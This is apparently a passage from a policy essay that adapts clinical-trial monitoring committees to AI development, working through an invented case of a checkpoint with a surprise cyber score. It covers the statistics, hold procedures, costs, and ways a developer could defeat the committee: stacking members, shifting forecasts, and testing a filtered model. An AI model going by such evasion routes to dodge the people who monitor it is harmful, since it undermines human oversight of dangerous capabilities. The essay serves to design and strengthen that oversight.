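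The best arrangement is probably to make short pauses binding and long ones advisory. A committee could order a stop of up to two weeks, which does limited damage if it is a mistake. For anything longer, it would make a recommendation, and a developer that disagreed would have to give its reasons to a regulator with the power to decide. A long halt can affect a whole industry, so someone answerable to the public should make that decision.

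The United States has no such regulator yet. Until it does, a developer could grant the two-week power by contract. The developer could also cancel the contract, so the charter should require it to give six months' notice and a public explanation if it does.

### An invented case: 62% instead of 40%

The company, committee and figures in this case are invented. A developer plans a long reinforcement learning run with five checkpoints. Before the run begins, it gives its forecasts to an AI monitoring committee of five outsiders. It expects the first checkpoint to score 40% on a cyber test of 100 tasks, in each of which the model tries to break into a practice network. The developer has built its security for a model that scores up to 50%.

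If the forecast is right, the score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The checkpoint scores 62%, which is 22 points, or 4.4 standard errors, above the forecast.

With five looks, the first O'Brien-Fleming boundary is 4.56, and the result just misses it. With the looser 5% error rate that some trials allow for harm, the boundary is about 3.92, and the result easily exceeds it. A committee that followed its boundary mechanically would therefore continue under the first and stop under the second, on the same evidence.

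Neither answer is reliable, because the calculation assumes that luck in the choice of tasks is the only source of error. The table shows what happens when that assumption changes.

| What the error allows for | Usual error | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, with 100 unrelated tasks | 5 points | 4.4 |
| Luck, with 20 groups of five similar tasks | 8.5 points | 2.6 |
| The developer's record of past forecasts | 11 points | 2.0 |

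The middle row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same group, so a model that solves one will often solve the others. The last row assumes that the developer's forecasts have typically missed by 11 points. By that measure the result is unusual for a single test, but if the developer runs 30 unrelated tests on each checkpoint, there is an even chance that at least one will beat its forecast by this much through ordinary forecasting error.

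O'Brien-Fleming boundaries are also strict early in a trial because there are few data and the next look will bring more evidence about the same drug. This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI development, where the next checkpoint will be a different and probably stronger model. Waiting for it won't show what the current model can do, so the committee has no reason to demand more evidence at the first checkpoint than at the last.

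It is more useful to compare the score with 50%, the success rate that the developer's security can handle, because this comparison doesn't depend on the forecast. If the model's true success rate were 50%, it would score 62% or more about 1% of the time with unrelated tasks, and about 8% of the time with the grouped ones. That is enough evidence to stop for a day or two and test again, but not enough for a long pause.

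### From the first signal to the decision

The test finishes at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. The software sends the score to the evaluator on duty, the head of safety and the committee's statistician at the same time, so none of them can withhold it from the others.

The evaluator spends ten minutes checking that the grading program worked and reading a few of the attacks. They look real, so she orders a hold, and a colleague who never works with the model carries it out. The training run stops, and the developer saves the model's latest state. The hold also stops internal use of the model and any test that gives it tools. Work on other models continues.

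By 3.10 the evaluator has written a one-page report with the forecast, the score, the test setup and a list of the systems the model could reach. Her hold expires after four hours, but the charter lets any one committee member extend it to three days. The member on call extends it at 5.30. He also tells a government agency that the developer has stopped work on a model because of a hacking score and is retesting it. He keeps the message short because nobody yet knows whether the score is right.

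Outside testers start work at 10.00 on isolated computers. They use 200 tasks that the developer has never seen, and no two depend on the same kind of flaw. They also give the original test to the previous model, which scored 31% last spring. It now scores 33%, so the new setup accounts for only about two points of the jump.

The checkpoint scores 58% on the new tasks, down from 62%. A lower score is expected when repeating a test that gave an alarming result. The margin of error runs from about 51% to 65%, so even the low end is slightly above the 50% that the developer's security can handle.

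At 17.00 on Wednesday the committee meets by video. In the open session, the developer's engineers explain that they recently added a large set of programming exercises, which may have taught the model more about security than they intended. The company's managers want to continue with closer monitoring. They point out that the model has never attacked anything it wasn't supposed to. This is a fair argument, because a model that is able to carry out attacks won't necessarily do so, but someone who stole the model could use it for that purpose.

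The managers leave at 18.00, and the members question the statistician and the lead tester in private. They ask whether the answers could have leaked into the training data, which is unlikely because nobody outside the testing team had seen the tasks. They ask what the second checkpoint might score if the trend continued, and the statistician guesses 70%, with little confidence. One member argues the case for continuing so that the others have to answer it.

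At 20.30 they vote four to one to keep the training run and ordinary internal use paused for up to 14 days from Tuesday. Safety tests and security repairs may continue on isolated computers. Any other model trained on the same exercises must have the cyber test before its next stage of training.

The chair sends the developer the decision, with the full figures and reasons. The chair and the developer then each send the government agency their own account, which includes the scores and the gap in security but not the details of the attacks. AstraZeneca's vaccine trial showed the value of letting a committee give its own account.

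Under current American law, this second notice would be voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external reporting under its response to critical safety incidents, but in the invented case no incident has occurred yet. A duty to report would have to come from the charter or a new law.

### Conditions for resuming

The committee gives the developer four conditions:

- The security of the training and test environments must be good enough for a model that scores 75%.
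- An outside team must spend several days trying to break out of those environments and fail.
- The developer must submit new forecasts for the remaining checkpoints. It must also run a small version of the cyber test every day and the full test every week.
- Someone outside the training team must write the best case against resuming, and the developer must answer it.

The outside attack is probably the most important condition, because OpenAI's first round of repairs was insufficient, as Kahn reported. Frequent small tests matter too, because a model that has surprised its developer once may do so again. *Certified Safe* recommends a similar mix, with cheap tests run very often and thorough ones less often.

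Four of the five members must vote to resume. The original pause needed only three votes, because a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than the theft of a model. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions. If the developer hasn't met the conditions after 14 days, the committee's power to order a pause expires. The committee can then only recommend a longer pause, and a regulator would settle any disagreement under the arrangement described above.

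### The price of a false alarm

Suppose the training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Each day of pause then costs about $5 million. A false alarm that the retest clears up within two days costs about $10 million, and a real alarm that leads to the full two-week pause costs about $70 million.

The cost of a missed alarm is much harder to estimate. Suppose that continuing with inadequate security creates a 5% chance of a major theft or attack that would do $20 billion of damage. Missing a real danger then costs $1 billion on average. If a pause removes that risk, it is worthwhile as long as slightly more than one alarm in 100 is real. A developer with ten alarms a year, nine of them false, would spend $160 million on pauses and prevent an average of $1 billion in damage.

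The developer's own costs would be very different. If it paid for only 2% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, a missed alarm would cost it $20 million on average. A pause costs $70 million, so the developer would save money by carrying on even if it were certain that the danger was real. Honest and careful managers might still pause, but against the company's financial interest. This is the strongest argument for giving the decision to somebody else.

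The result depends heavily on the invented figures. If lost sales and a lost lead made each day of a stop ten times as expensive, about one alarm in four would have to be real to justify the stops. If the chance of a disaster were 0.1% instead of 5%, the average damage would be only $20 million and the two-week pause wouldn't be worth it for anyone. Nobody has measured this chance well. A committee should ask the developer and outside security experts for separate estimates before any alarm, when neither knows which answer will be convenient.

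### How the same case could fail

Suppose two of the five members have ties to the developer. One owns shares in it, and the other is negotiating a consulting contract with it, as the chair of the VIGOR committee did with Merck. Without lying, they can say that the new exercises explain the jump, that 51% is almost 50%, and that another retest would be wise before anyone wastes millions of dollars. By raising these reasonable points, they could keep the committee talking until the three-day hold expires.

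If each of five impartial members has an 80% chance of voting to pause, and they decide independently, the chance of at least three votes is 94%. If two of the five seats go to people who will never vote to pause, the other three members must all agree, and the chance falls to 51%. Real members influence one another, so a persuasive chair could lower the chance further. A charter can remove the incentive to delay by keeping the hold in force until the committee votes, but it can't make up for members who shouldn't have been appointed.

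The committee would find it harder to notice if the developer withheld data. The developer could have run cheap weekly tests, seen the score climbing and quietly raised its forecast to 55%. A score of 62% would then be seven points, or 1.4 standard errors, above the forecast and would not count as a surprise. The committee can prevent this by keeping its own dated copy of the forecast. Comparing the score with the 50% security limit would also expose the problem, unless the developer had changed the limit too.

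The developer could also give the outside testers a version of the model with its safety filters on. This version might refuse a third of the tasks and score 38%. Every figure the committee saw would be accurate, but it would conclude that the first result was a fluke and lift the hold on Wednesday evening. The committee would then have made things worse, because the developer could tell the government that independent experts had cleared the model.

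The committee's statistician could catch this only by choosing the version of the model, watching the test and reading the complete logs. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, require the company to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions in training, testing and internal use. These records would help only if the statistician could open them without asking permission. The terms that Mowshowitz and NPR criticised may not allow that.

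The simplest way for a developer under pressure to withhold a result would be to postpone the cyber test until after the run, leaving the evaluator with no score to report at 2.00 on Tuesday morning. The charter must therefore fix the test dates as well as the response to the results, and a missed test should stop the run just as an alarming score would.
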